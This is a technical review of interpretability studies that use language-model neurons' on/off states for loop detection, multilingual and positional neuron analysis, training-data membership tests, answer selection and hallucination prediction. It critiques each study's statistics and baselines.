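The detector's accuracy is higher for Llama2-13B than for Gemma2-2B, although it missed half the loops in Llama2-13B and only 8% in Gemma2-2B. The reason is the class balance, the share of test texts that are loops. If that share is $\pi$, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

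$$\text{accuracy} = \pi R + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

For Llama2-13B, this equation gives a $\pi$ of about 10%. Missing half the loops therefore lowers accuracy by only about 5 points, and a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 90% accurate. The results are consistent with a test set of as few as eight loops, of which the detector caught four, so the recall of 0.50 is very uncertain. The share of loops ranges from 10% to 50% across models. Yu and colleagues don't explain this variation, and they describe the data as having the same number of loops for every model.

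They suggest that the detector does better on newer models because those have more consistent activation patterns. Their own results don't support this, because the detector did much better on the two Vicuna models than on Llama 2, and they describe Vicuna as a version of the original Llama, which is older. A different explanation is that they seem to have used one detector for all six models. Raw similarity scores aren't comparable between models, so a pattern learned mostly from some models may fail on others.

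Loops are much rarer in everyday use than in the test data, so false alarms matter more. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses and 100 of them are loops. With a recall of 0.83, the detector would catch 83. About 22,000 of the ordinary responses would be long enough to check, and at a false positive rate of 2.59%, the detector would wrongly stop about 570 of them. Only about one alarm in eight would be a real loop. There could be even more false alarms if the 2.59% refers to a single check, because the detector checks a long response hundreds of times.

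### Why repeated text produces repeated bits

Yu and colleagues report neither a chance baseline for the similarity scores nor the rule for counting a neuron as activated, so the scores are hard to interpret. The 0.85 for ordinary text would be no higher than chance if every neuron fired on 8% of tokens, but far above chance if every neuron fired on 35%.

Loops may score higher than ordinary text because their text repeats, since low firing rates alone don't explain the difference. When a passage repeats word for word, each token is the same as in the earlier copy, and its recent context is nearly the same. Many neurons respond to the token and its recent context, so they will be in the same state both times. The high similarity may therefore show only that the text is repetitive, which a program can check without looking inside the model.

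In a standard language model, the weights and the tokens so far determine every activation, apart from rounding, so the bits can't contain information about a loop that isn't already in the text and the weights. But they may make that information easier to use. For example, two passages with the same meaning but different words might have similar patterns in later layers, while a search for repeated words would miss the repetition. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the bits help in this way, because they didn't compare their detector with one that uses only text.

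### Detectors that use only the text

Text-based detection is simple enough to run while a model generates. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes a reasoning model and a detector that searches a window of recent text for repeated n-grams (sequences of *n* adjacent symbols). The detector runs only periodically because endless loops of whole sentences or paragraphs were more common than repeated characters.

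Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, give figures for a text-only detector. They studied loops in Google's Gemma 4 models, which often get stuck on long factual lists. When they asked one of the models to list the 88 constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and then every entry up to number 88 was "Volans". Their detector reports a loop in either of two cases:

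- The text ends with a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row.
- At least four consecutive lines are identical after removing list numbers and differences in capitals and spacing.

A detector that uses two rules, with no training and no access to neurons, had a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.85 when compared with human judgements of 81 outputs. The human judges did not know the detector's answers. Yu and colleagues' activation-based detector did slightly better, with an average recall of 0.83 and an average F1 of 0.87.

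This comparison isn't fair because the models, prompts and labels differ. Lazaridis and colleagues also tested finished outputs of up to 1,536 tokens, whereas Yu and colleagues designed their detector to work from 400 tokens onwards. But the scores are similar enough that a text-only comparison could substantially change how we interpret Yu and colleagues' results.

Both rules detect only exact repeats, so they would miss the database instructions in which only the table name changed. Lazaridis and colleagues describe a harder case that they call doom looping. With response limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, their two larger models sometimes spent thousands of tokens trying to recall a fact, such as the title of a television episode, and rejecting each attempt. Some of these responses ended up repeating exactly, but others kept changing the wording, so the detector missed them.

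Text-only detectors can also disagree. Lazaridis and colleagues ran two of them on the same 400 responses from another model, Qwen3.5-4B. Their own detector flagged 74 responses, while the Antidoom project's detector, which looks for repeated spans of text, flagged 181. Comparing an activation-based detector with text-only detection therefore requires human labels and more than one text baseline.

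*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) proposes a text-only test for whether a model that revises its own answer several times is just rewording it. The test reports a loop if the last three versions barely differ in meaning, measured by text embeddings, and contain almost no new three-word sequences. DeVilling expected precision above 0.85 and recall above 0.80, but had not yet checked the test against human labels.

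### Warnings before the text repeats

A detector based on internal values would be most useful if it warned of a loop before the text visibly repeats. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Circular Reasoning* with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They used continuous hidden states rather than on/off states.

They first averaged the last layer's hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In their examples, the model began to cycle through the same few clusters before it repeated any sentence word for word. The sentences in this phase had different wording but much the same meaning, and they often began with "But" or "Wait".

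To turn this into a warning, they trained a linear classifier to give each sentence a score $x_i$ for how much its hidden state resembles those in a loop. They then added up the scores with a method called CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here *r* is the average score in normal text. The sum stays near zero when scores are ordinary and grows when several high scores come close together. If *r* is 0.2 and five sentences score 0.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the sums are 0, 0.7, 1.6, 2.2 and 2.9. If a warning requires three sums in a row above a threshold of 1.5, it comes at the fifth sentence.

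Across eight models, the method gave a warning before 64–76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text repeated. It also gave false warnings on 24–34% of responses without loops. These false-warning rates are far too high for stopping a model automatically, though Duan and colleagues call them low. Any warning before a loop counts as a success, so some successes are probably false alarms in texts that happened to loop later.

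This is better evidence for a useful internal signal than Yu and colleagues provide, because a search for exact repeats can't find a loop that hasn't started. But Duan and colleagues didn't test other text-only methods either. They found that words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually common just before a loop, so counting these words might give a similar warning. Comparing text embeddings might also show that the sentences have become similar in meaning.

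*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) finds signals of repetition in the early layers of models that process images and text, and corresponding changes in text-only models. A baseline that detects repetition from the text alone would help show what the internal signal adds.

### How to test whether the bits add anything

The most direct test would train three classifiers of the same kind, one on text features, one on bits, and one on both. For each token, the text features could include the length of the longest passage ending there that also occurs earlier, and how similar the current sentence is in meaning to previous ones. All three should classify the same responses at the same point, for example after 400 tokens, and every response should be at least that long.

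The ordinary responses should include plenty of legitimate repetition, such as tables, song lyrics and computer code. The loops should come from several kinds of prompt. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition learned from examples in the prompt, and found that different mechanisms can produce repetition. A detector trained only on prompts chosen to cause loops may therefore fail on the constellation list.

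The researcher would set each classifier's threshold to give the same false alarm rate, say 1%, then compare how many loops each one catches and how early. The on/off states add useful information if the classifier given both them and the text clearly beats the one given only the text. They are most likely to help with loops whose wording changes and in the period before exact repetition begins.

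A second test would compare similarity scores between loops and ordinary text, using only pairs of tokens whose previous 20 tokens are identical. If the pairs from loops still match on more bits, recent wording alone doesn't explain their high similarity.

It would also help to run the looping text through another model that didn't generate it. If the loop can be detected equally well from that model's on/off states, the signal probably reflects the repetitive text rather than something specific to the model that produced the loop.

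## Counting and matching active neurons across texts and answers

A search for repetition compares tokens within one text. Other studies count how often each neuron is on across many texts to find what it responds to, or compare the sets of neurons that different texts or answers activate. The totals are easy to compute, but differences between them are harder to explain because texts that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

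### Dead, token-detecting and positional neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) used only on/off states to study OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT has plain MLPs with ReLU, so they counted a neuron as on whenever its activation was not zero. They loaded one layer at a time, which let them run even the largest model on a single graphics card.

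Voita and colleagues first looked for neurons that never fired on a sample of over 20 million tokens, which included encyclopedia articles, maths problems, computer code, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons stayed off throughout. They call these neurons dead, though they note that some may respond to something too rare to occur in the sample. For example, a neuron that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 14% chance of staying off for 20 million.

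Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of each model. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent simple things, such as which word is present. A large model has enough neurons to use a separate one for each of these, and each of those neurons is off most of the time. Later layers represent more meanings than they have neurons, so each neuron has to help represent many of them.

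The live neurons in the first half support this explanation. Many of them are token detectors, which Voita and colleagues found with a three-step rule:

1. Keep a neuron if between one and five different tokens account for at least 95% of its firings.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones that switch the neuron on at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its firings.

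With few exceptions, a token detector is on when the current token belongs to a short list and off otherwise. The list usually contains variants of one word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors. Each layer covers at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover more than 10,000, because each one mostly detects tokens that the layers below it do not. Voita and colleagues found similar detectors for sequences of two and three tokens.

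They compared each detector's output column with the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers. More than 80% of the detectors lower the scores of the tokens that switch them on. This makes sense because the residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. The on/off bits alone would not have shown this, since they record when a neuron fires but not what it adds to the residual stream.

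#### Neurons that follow position

Some neurons respond to a token's position in the text and hardly at all to its content. To find them, Voita and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $p_t$ is a neuron's firing rate at position *t* over many texts of *T* tokens, and $\bar{p}$ is its overall firing rate, then

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p_t\log\frac{p_t}{\bar{p}} + (1-p_t)\log\frac{1-p_t}{1-\bar{p}}\right]$$

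*I* is zero if the neuron fires equally often at every position. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if the neuron is always on in the first half of a text and always off in the second. Voita and colleagues used texts of 2,048 tokens and counted a neuron as positional if *I* exceeded 0.05. This cut-off misses some neurons whose state is completely determined by position. For example, *I* is only 0.03 for a neuron that always fires at the first ten positions and never afterwards.

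In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons switch on and off in regular ranges of positions. The ranges are shifted copies of one another, and all ten neurons are needed to cover every position. Such alternating neurons are the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, while larger models have only less precise patterns.

OPT receives each token's absolute position as part of its input, so Voita and colleagues trained two small models, one with this information and one without. Both developed positional neurons, but only the model with position information had alternating ones.

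Positional neurons can distort comparisons between texts. Two unrelated tokens will have the same bits for these neurons simply because both are at position 300.

### What carries over to models without ReLU

Voita and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other activation functions. The results also don't hold for every model that uses ReLU. OPT's 350M model has no dead neurons, and its neurons respond to a much wider range of tokens. Unlike the rest of the OPT family, it normalises after each attention and MLP block instead of before.

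Two of the findings, the positional neurons and the suppression of detected tokens, seem to extend beyond ReLU. Voita and colleagues report that later work by Gurnee and colleagues confirmed both in GPT-2 models, which use GELU. Gerstner and Schütze describe a related type of neuron in gated models, the depletion neuron, which removes from the residual stream the direction that its gate responds to. They identify these neurons from the angles between the gate, up and output weights, without running any text through the model. A depletion neuron is not necessarily a token detector, because the direction it removes need not correspond to one token.

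Dead neurons are harder to define in models that use SiLU or GELU, because these functions almost never output exactly zero. A researcher could instead count neurons that never exceed some threshold, but the count would depend on the threshold.

### How many neurons a prompt activates

#### Written-out reasoning

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with chain-of-thought prompts, which contain worked examples that lead the model to write out its reasoning. They used six models and nine sets of questions, gave four examples in each prompt, and limited answers to 300 tokens. They counted the active neurons in all layers and averaged the count over the generated tokens.

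Chain-of-thought prompts generally activated fewer neurons in Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice maths problems in AQuA, the average number of active neurons per token fell by 3.7%, from about 820,000 to 790,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that breaking a problem into steps lets the model use a smaller, more relevant set of neurons at each step.

According to the paper's abstract, chain-of-thought activates fewer neurons on open-ended tasks and more on tasks with a fixed list of answers. But the total number of active neurons fell on AQuA, which has a fixed list of answers. The increase applies only to the later layers, where chain-of-thought activated more neurons on AQuA, coin-flip questions and yes/no questions about sport, and fewer on open-ended maths problems.

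The words in the answers could explain much of this. An ordinary prompt produces little more than "The answer is (e)", while a chain-of-thought answer contains sentences, numbers and sums. The two averages therefore cover different kinds of token, which may activate different numbers of neurons regardless of what the model is computing. A fairer comparison would count active neurons only at words that occur in both answers. Yang and colleagues compared token probabilities this way, using the phrase "answer is", but did not do the same for neurons.

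#### The same input in several languages

Mu and colleagues gave models the same text in several languages at once. In Qwen-14B, about 27% of neurons were on at the generated tokens. As they added languages, the translations improved and this share fell slightly, although they had expected the extra languages to activate more neurons.

They found similar changes on other tasks. In the table, the first and last tasks are to judge whether one statement follows from another, and the middle one is to simplify a text. Higher scores are better.

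| Model and task | Prompt | Score | Neurons on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, German inference | German only | 78.2 | 29.5% |
| | with three translations | 80.7 | 29.3% |
| Qwen-14B, simplification | English only | 46.2 | 28.7% |
| | with three translations | 49.0 | 28.4% |
| Bloomz-176B, English inference | English only | 76.5 | 4.4% |
| | with three translations | 82.0 | 4.3% |
| | with five worked examples | 80.1 | 4.1% |
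| | with both | 81.2 | 3.9% |

Mu and colleagues compare the effect to synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain removes connections it rarely uses. But in the Bloomz results, the prompt with the highest score had the second-highest share of active neurons, so a smaller share doesn't always mean a better answer.

Another of their experiments also suggests that the share of active neurons depends on the form of the prompt at least as much as on the quality of the output. They took human translations of a German sentence into five languages and translated them back into German, so that the prompt contained several German versions of the sentence. This activated more neurons than the original prompt but also improved Qwen-14B's translations into English, from 45.5 to 46.6 BLEU (a score for overlap with a reference translation).

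### Neurons that respond to one language

A total over all neurons can hide large changes in a few of them. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that fire often in one or two languages and seldom in others. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens with a positive gate value in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They then divided these firing rates $p_k$ by their sum and computed the entropy, which is low when one language dominates:

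$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

With seven languages, a neuron that fires equally often in all of them has an entropy of 1.95. One that fires on 60% of Chinese tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 0.75. Dividing the firing rates by their sum removes their overall size, so a neuron that fires on one Chinese token in a million and never in the other languages has an entropy of zero. Tang, Luo and colleagues therefore also required a neuron to fire often in at least one language, on more than 51.5% of tokens for LLaMA-2 70B.

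"Language-Specific Neurons: The Key to Multilingual Capabilities in Large Language Models" selects about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B and concludes that a tiny proportion of neurons accounts for most of a model's ability in a language. The selection rule set that proportion at 1%, so the distribution of the neurons is more informative. English had 836 specific neurons, while each of the other six languages had about 5,000 to 6,200. The second layer contained about 7,000 of the selected neurons and the last four layers more than 1,000 each, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each.

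To explain this distribution, *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that some neurons move the model's internal representation between a language's own region and a region that all languages share. The neurons that move it out of the shared region in preparation for output had a similar distribution to language-specific neurons.

#### Switching the neurons off

Tang, Luo and colleagues tested the neurons in LLaMA-2 70B by setting their activations to zero and asking the model general questions. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

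| Language | No neurons off | Random neurons off | That language's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

Switching off the Chinese neurons hardly affected Vietnamese, which still scored 3.64, so the damage was partly specific to the language. Related languages were harder to separate, since switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score to 2.57, almost as low as switching off the French neurons did.

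The random control is weaker than it looks because most random neurons fire less often than the selected ones and come from other layers. The selected neurons fire on more than half of tokens in at least one language, and many are in the second layer. A better control would use neurons from the same layers that fire as often as the selected ones, but at similar rates in every language.

#### Using the neurons to improve a language

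If these neurons give a model its ability in a language, adjusting them might help with languages the model handles poorly. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English tasks and tested the models in other languages. During the tests, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with fixed values, such as each neuron's average in that language.

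This gave no consistent improvement. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best gains with Llama were below one percentage point, and many changes lowered the score. Training only the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and training random neurons worked about as well.

Mondal and colleagues also conclude that setting the neurons to zero does little harm to task performance, though it makes the model worse at predicting text. Their results support this for the sentence test but not for question answering. The scores below are for neurons they chose with the entropy rule. Question-answering scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one.

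| Model and task | Language | Unchanged | Neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, sentence test | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| | Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1, question answering | Vietnamese | 41 | 32 |
| | Hindi | 38 | 23 |
| | Chinese | 56 | 33 |
| Mistral Nemo, question answering | Vietnamese | 39 | 13 |
| | Hindi | 38 | 22 |
| | Chinese | 47 | 14 |

The sentence test may be less sensitive because the model only has to choose a label, whereas question answering depends on exact words in the language. These losses fit Tang, Luo and colleagues' finding that the neurons matter for producing text in a language. The two papers are compatible because removing neurons can damage an ability even if adjusting them can't improve it.

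Mondal and colleagues saw little loss in question answering when they chose neurons by a second rule, based on how often a neuron's activation exceeds a 90th-percentile threshold. Their printed formula uses each neuron's own 90th percentile in the language, so every neuron exceeds it on 10% of tokens and the rule can't rank them. They may have used one threshold for all neurons instead. The rule also uses data from only one language at a time, so it can select neurons that are just as active in every language.

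### Neurons that respond to training data

Overlap between active neurons might also show whether a model saw a text during training, which matters for disputes about copyright. Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, start with 100 texts known to be in the training data and 100 that are not. Their method then works as follows:

1. Count a neuron as on for a text if its output exceeds 1.0.
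2. Call it a "member" neuron if it is on for more than 1.5 times as large a share of training texts as of other texts, and a "non-member" neuron if the reverse holds.
3. Choose the ten layers in which member neurons most outnumber non-member neurons.
4. For a new text, find the share of member neurons and the share of non-member neurons that are on in each of these layers, and average each share over the layers.
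5. Divide the first average by the second. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data.

For example, if a text activates 30% of the member neurons and 20% of the non-member neurons, the ratio is 1.5. Some neurons get their label by chance, because a neuron that is on for two training texts and one other text counts as a member neuron.

On news articles with OPT-6.7B, the method had an AUC of 99.7%, compared with 71.8% for an earlier method that uses the model's token probabilities. The AUC is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data, so guessing gives 50%.

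This near-perfect result may come from detecting machine-altered text rather than from the model's memory of its training data. Earlier tests often used older texts as training data and newer ones as the comparison, so a detector could succeed by recognising the period. To avoid this, Tang, Zhu and Yang took all their articles from August 2017 and had other models alter half of them. Some were translated into French and back, some had 15% of their tokens replaced, and some were reworded by a language model. The training texts are therefore human writing, while the others are partly machine-made. Neurons that respond to awkward or unusual phrasing could separate the two groups even if the model had never seen either.

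One could check this by running the same method on a model trained on neither group. If the AUC is also close to 100%, the neurons are detecting the alterations. Unaltered articles from the same month that the model had not seen would be an even better comparison, but they are hard to find when developers don't publish their training data.

### Matching neurons to a known state

A task with known internal states avoids some of this uncertainty. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-like model to track a system with 60 possible states. The model reads a series of moves and writes the state after each one. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the current move, so there are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of state and move, and exactly 60 of them lead to each state.

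The researchers compared the combinations that activated each neuron with the 60 that lead to each state. They matched 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP layer to a state, 79.6% in the layer before it, and 38.7% in the one before that. About 15.5% of the neurons in the last layer matched a state perfectly. Different moves that led to the same state activated much the same neurons, which differed from those activated for other states.

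This shows that a set of active neurons can identify what a model has computed, even when the inputs differ. But the researchers trained the model on this one task and knew the correct state at every step. In a general language model, nobody has a list of the states to look for, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

### Choosing an answer by its active neurons

Chen and colleagues' method, Neuron Agreement Decoding, chooses among answers when no one knows which is correct. It compares how much the answers' neuron sets overlap instead of comparing their text. Majority voting, a common method, samples many answers and picks the most frequent result. This works for numbers and multiple-choice options but not for computer programs, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

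For each question, the model writes 64 answers. At every token, the method marks the 500 neurons with the highest contribution scores, and an answer's set contains every neuron marked at least once. The method then computes the Jaccard index for every pair of answers. Chen and colleagues tried four ways to choose from the results:

- **kNN:** add up each answer's *k* highest similarities and pick the answer with the highest total.
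- **Medoid:** do the same with all its similarities.
- **DBSCAN:** group similar answers with a clustering algorithm, then pick the medoid of the largest group.
- **MinAct:** ignore similarity and pick the answer with the fewest neurons in its set.

Suppose answer A activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, answer B activates 1, 2, 3 and 4, and answer C activates 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The Jaccard index is 0.75 for A and B, 0.29 for A and C, and 0.43 for B and C. B's two values have the highest sum, 1.18, so the medoid rule picks B. MinAct picks A, which activates the fewest neurons.

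#### Results on maths, science and code

Chen and colleagues tested three models, two based on Qwen3-4B and one on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-4B-Think, which reasons at length before answering. AIME is a maths competition, GPQA contains difficult science questions, and the last three columns show results on programming tests.

| Method | AIME | GPQA | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MBPP |
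|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 74.6 | 66.3 | 96.0 | 61.9 | 84.6 |
| Majority vote | 86.7 | 68.2 | – | – | – |
| kNN | 85.0 | 68.7 | 98.2 | 61.7 | 86.0 |
| Medoid | 81.7 | 66.2 | 97.0 | 59.3 | 85.2 |
| DBSCAN | 83.4 | 66.2 | 97.6 | 59.9 | 85.0 |
| MinAct | 85.0 | 66.7 | 92.7 | 58.1 | 83.8 |

On the 60 AIME problems, kNN solved 51 and majority voting solved 52, so they were practically equal. Picking one answer to each problem at random would solve 44.8 on average, with a standard deviation of at most 3.4. Both methods are therefore probably better than a random choice, though 60 problems are too few to measure the gain precisely.

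The results for the other models were less favourable to kNN. With the 8B model, kNN and majority voting both scored 78.3% on AIME. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before answering, majority voting scored 66.7%, MinAct 61.7% and kNN only 55.0%, close to the average answer's 51.7%.

On code, 18 of Chen and colleagues' 36 scores (three models, four selection rules and three programming tests) are below the average answer, although they state in their abstract that the method consistently beats it. Picking programs at random would also be expected to fall below the average about half the time. MinAct was below it in seven of nine cases. kNN was below it in four of nine, and its average gain across all nine was about 0.3 percentage points.

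The baseline for these comparisons also differs between tables. Chen and colleagues report 61.9% for the average answer of Qwen3-4B-Think on LiveCodeBench in their main results, but 58.7% in a later table. That difference is larger than most of the differences between methods.

#### What a small set of neurons means

MinAct relies on Chen and colleagues' finding that correct answers activate fewer neurons than incorrect ones. To check this, they also tried picking the answer that activated the most neurons. Picking the answer that activated the fewest was clearly better on maths and science. On code the difference was small, and sometimes picking the one that activated the most was better.

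The method marks exactly 500 neurons at every token, so if two answers are equally long, the one with the larger set of marked neurons has more turnover among its highest-scoring neurons. The finding therefore does not mean that the model is less active when it is right.

Longer answers are one possible reason for the larger sets, since a model that is stuck may write more. An unusually long answer will also agree poorly with the rest because its set is larger. If one set has 20,000 neurons and another has 40,000, their Jaccard index can't exceed 0.5, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

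Chen and colleagues reply that length doesn't explain the difference, because correct answers had activated fewer neurons than incorrect ones by the same token position. This is a good reply, although the evidence comes from a preliminary experiment with one model on AIME 2024. Difficulty could still have affected the comparison, if harder questions both activated more neurons and led to more wrong answers. MinAct avoids this issue because it chooses among answers to the same question.

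Matching positions doesn't rule out topic variety as an explanation, however. An answer that tries algebra, then geometry, then a list of cases will use more different words and ideas than one that follows a single method. The neuron scores also depend directly on which token the model produces, so more varied wording should add more neurons to the count. Chen and colleagues accept part of this explanation, since they say incorrect answers repeatedly change strategy. The neuron count may then be an indirect measure of how varied the text is, which a program could estimate by counting different words.

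The count also rises with the entropy of the model's token probabilities, so the model activates more distinct neurons when it is less certain of the next word. Chen and colleagues argue that the neuron sets contain more information than entropy does, because answers with similar sets can have different entropy. That is true, but the extra information may not be about whether an answer is correct. They compare their method only with the average answer and majority voting, not with existing methods that select answers by the model's confidence.

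#### Choosing after 32 tokens

Chen and colleagues also chose an answer after only 32 tokens and let the model finish just that one. For Qwen3-4B-Think on AIME, this reduced generated tokens from 55.2 million to about 1.3 million. The four selection rules scored between 80.0% and 81.7%.

The saving of almost 98% comes from finishing one answer instead of 64, so choosing that answer at random would save about as much. A random answer scores 74.6%, so looking at neurons gains about three or four more correct answers out of 60 problems. On GPQA, none of the four rules helped the 8B model score above its average answer, and three scored below it.

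Waiting for more tokens before choosing an answer didn't reliably help. The kNN rule scored 86.7% when it chose after 4,096 tokens and 85.0% when it used complete answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that later tokens add noise, but the two scores differ by only one problem.

The 32-token test is still useful because all 64 beginnings have the same length, so length can't explain any gain. Wording is the remaining alternative explanation, and a researcher could test it by replacing each neuron set with the set of words in the same 32 tokens and applying the same selection rules. If selecting by words found correct answers equally often, there would be no reason to record the neurons for this purpose.

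## Testing whether a pattern drives the model's behaviour

A neuron that fires whenever a model repeats itself may be helping to cause the repetition, or it may be responding to repeated text that other neurons produced. Its on/off record looks the same in both cases, so a researcher has to change the neuron's state and see whether the model behaves differently. Before that, the researcher should run two easier tests to check whether the pattern predicts the behaviour in new text, and whether it does so better than the text itself.

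### Prediction on held-out text

Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 MLP neurons. Suppose each one fires at random on half of all answers, and a researcher compares ten correct answers with ten wrong ones. A single neuron has a 1 in 524,288 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, but the chance that at least one of the 348,160 does is about 50%. Testing the chosen neurons on new answers rules out this kind of luck.

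*H-Neurons* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons distinguishes a model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) from its correct answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked this claim in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or never. A classifier designed to use few neurons then selected between two and nine, depending on the model and the questions. The classifier used a continuous measure of each neuron's contribution, but the same tests apply to on/off values.

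On held-out data, the classifier for Gemma 3 4B had an AUC of 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for general trivia and 0.63 for questions from web searches (guessing gives 0.50). Classifiers trained on one set of questions also beat guessing on the other two. Cavus and colleagues say they exceeded the original results on two of the three sets, but they compare gains in AUC with gains in accuracy, which are different measures.

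### Comparison with the text alone

Because every question had either ten right answers or none, a classifier could do well by recognising hard questions, such as those about obscure people, and the wording alone might be enough for that. Training a second classifier on the text would test this, as in the proposed test for loop detectors. If it does equally well, the neurons add nothing to the prediction. None of the five checks that Cavus and colleagues propose includes this comparison.

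A pattern that fails this test may still cause the behaviour. Neurons respond to text, so a neuron that only detects obscure names could still lead the model to invent an answer. The comparison can show that the pattern gives the researcher no information beyond what the text already provides.

### Switching neurons off and on

To switch a neuron off, a researcher replaces its activation with zero, its average or its resting value. If the model's behaviour changes, the neuron affects it. If it doesn't, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other neurons may supply the same information.

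Neurons that could substitute for the selected ones seem to be common. Of the 22 neurons Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the average Jaccard index between selections was 0.45 to 0.69. The classifier was probably picking somewhat arbitrarily from groups of similar neurons, so switching off the one it picked would leave the rest of the group working.

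Forcing a neuron on is harder than forcing it off because the researcher has to choose the activation's magnitude, and in a gated MLP possibly its sign, which the bit doesn't record. The neuron's average activation when it is on is a reasonable first choice. Multiplying the current activation is less suitable because it may leave the neuron off. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a neuron at 0.02 would still be off after a fourfold increase. It's best to try several values within the neuron's usual range and report the effect of each. A value far outside that range may disrupt the model whichever neuron the researcher picks.

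### Random neurons as a control

Switching off any group of neurons may do some damage. To rule this out as the explanation, the researcher repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. These should come from the same layers as the language-specific neurons and have similar firing rates and output magnitudes.

Cavus and colleagues matched the layers and the number of neurons, but not the firing rates. The table gives the share of correct answers.

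| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

They conclude that changing the selected neurons has a significant effect beyond that of changing random ones. But they tested the effect for significance against the unchanged model, not against the model with random neurons changed. On trivia, changing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from changing the selected ones.

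Another problem is that switching these neurons off lowered accuracy in both models. If the neurons caused hallucinations, accuracy should have risen. The classifier could select both neurons that favour correct answers and neurons that favour wrong ones, so their effects may have partly cancelled out. These results show that the neurons predict hallucinations, but they are weak evidence that the neurons cause them.

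### Removing an MLP and removing one neuron in GPT-2 Small

In Layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small, neuron 2123 tends to fire when seven usually-on neurons are off. To test whether this pattern matters, Balogh first set the output of the whole Layer 11 MLP to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. He grouped the results by how many of the seven neurons had been on.

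| Usually-on neurons firing | Tokens | Perplexity with the MLP | Perplexity without it | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,351 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 19,121 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 52,994 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 145,927 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 129,358 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% |

The MLP clearly helps prediction, and it helps most where none of the seven neurons fires. But the intervention changed the MLP, not the pattern, which Balogh used only to sort the tokens. The relation between the pattern and the size of the effect is therefore still a correlation. The kind of token might explain this correlation, since he reports that the tokens with none of the seven on are mostly function words such as "a", "the" and "to". A comparison with the text alone could test this by sorting the same tokens by word and checking whether the seven neurons still predict the size of the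 effect.

He then set neuron 2123 to zero, which changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, however many of the seven were on. Forcing it on where all seven were on also had no measurable effect, though he doesn't give the value he used. If it was just over 0.1, the test was weak, because more than half of the neuron's firings are above 1.0.

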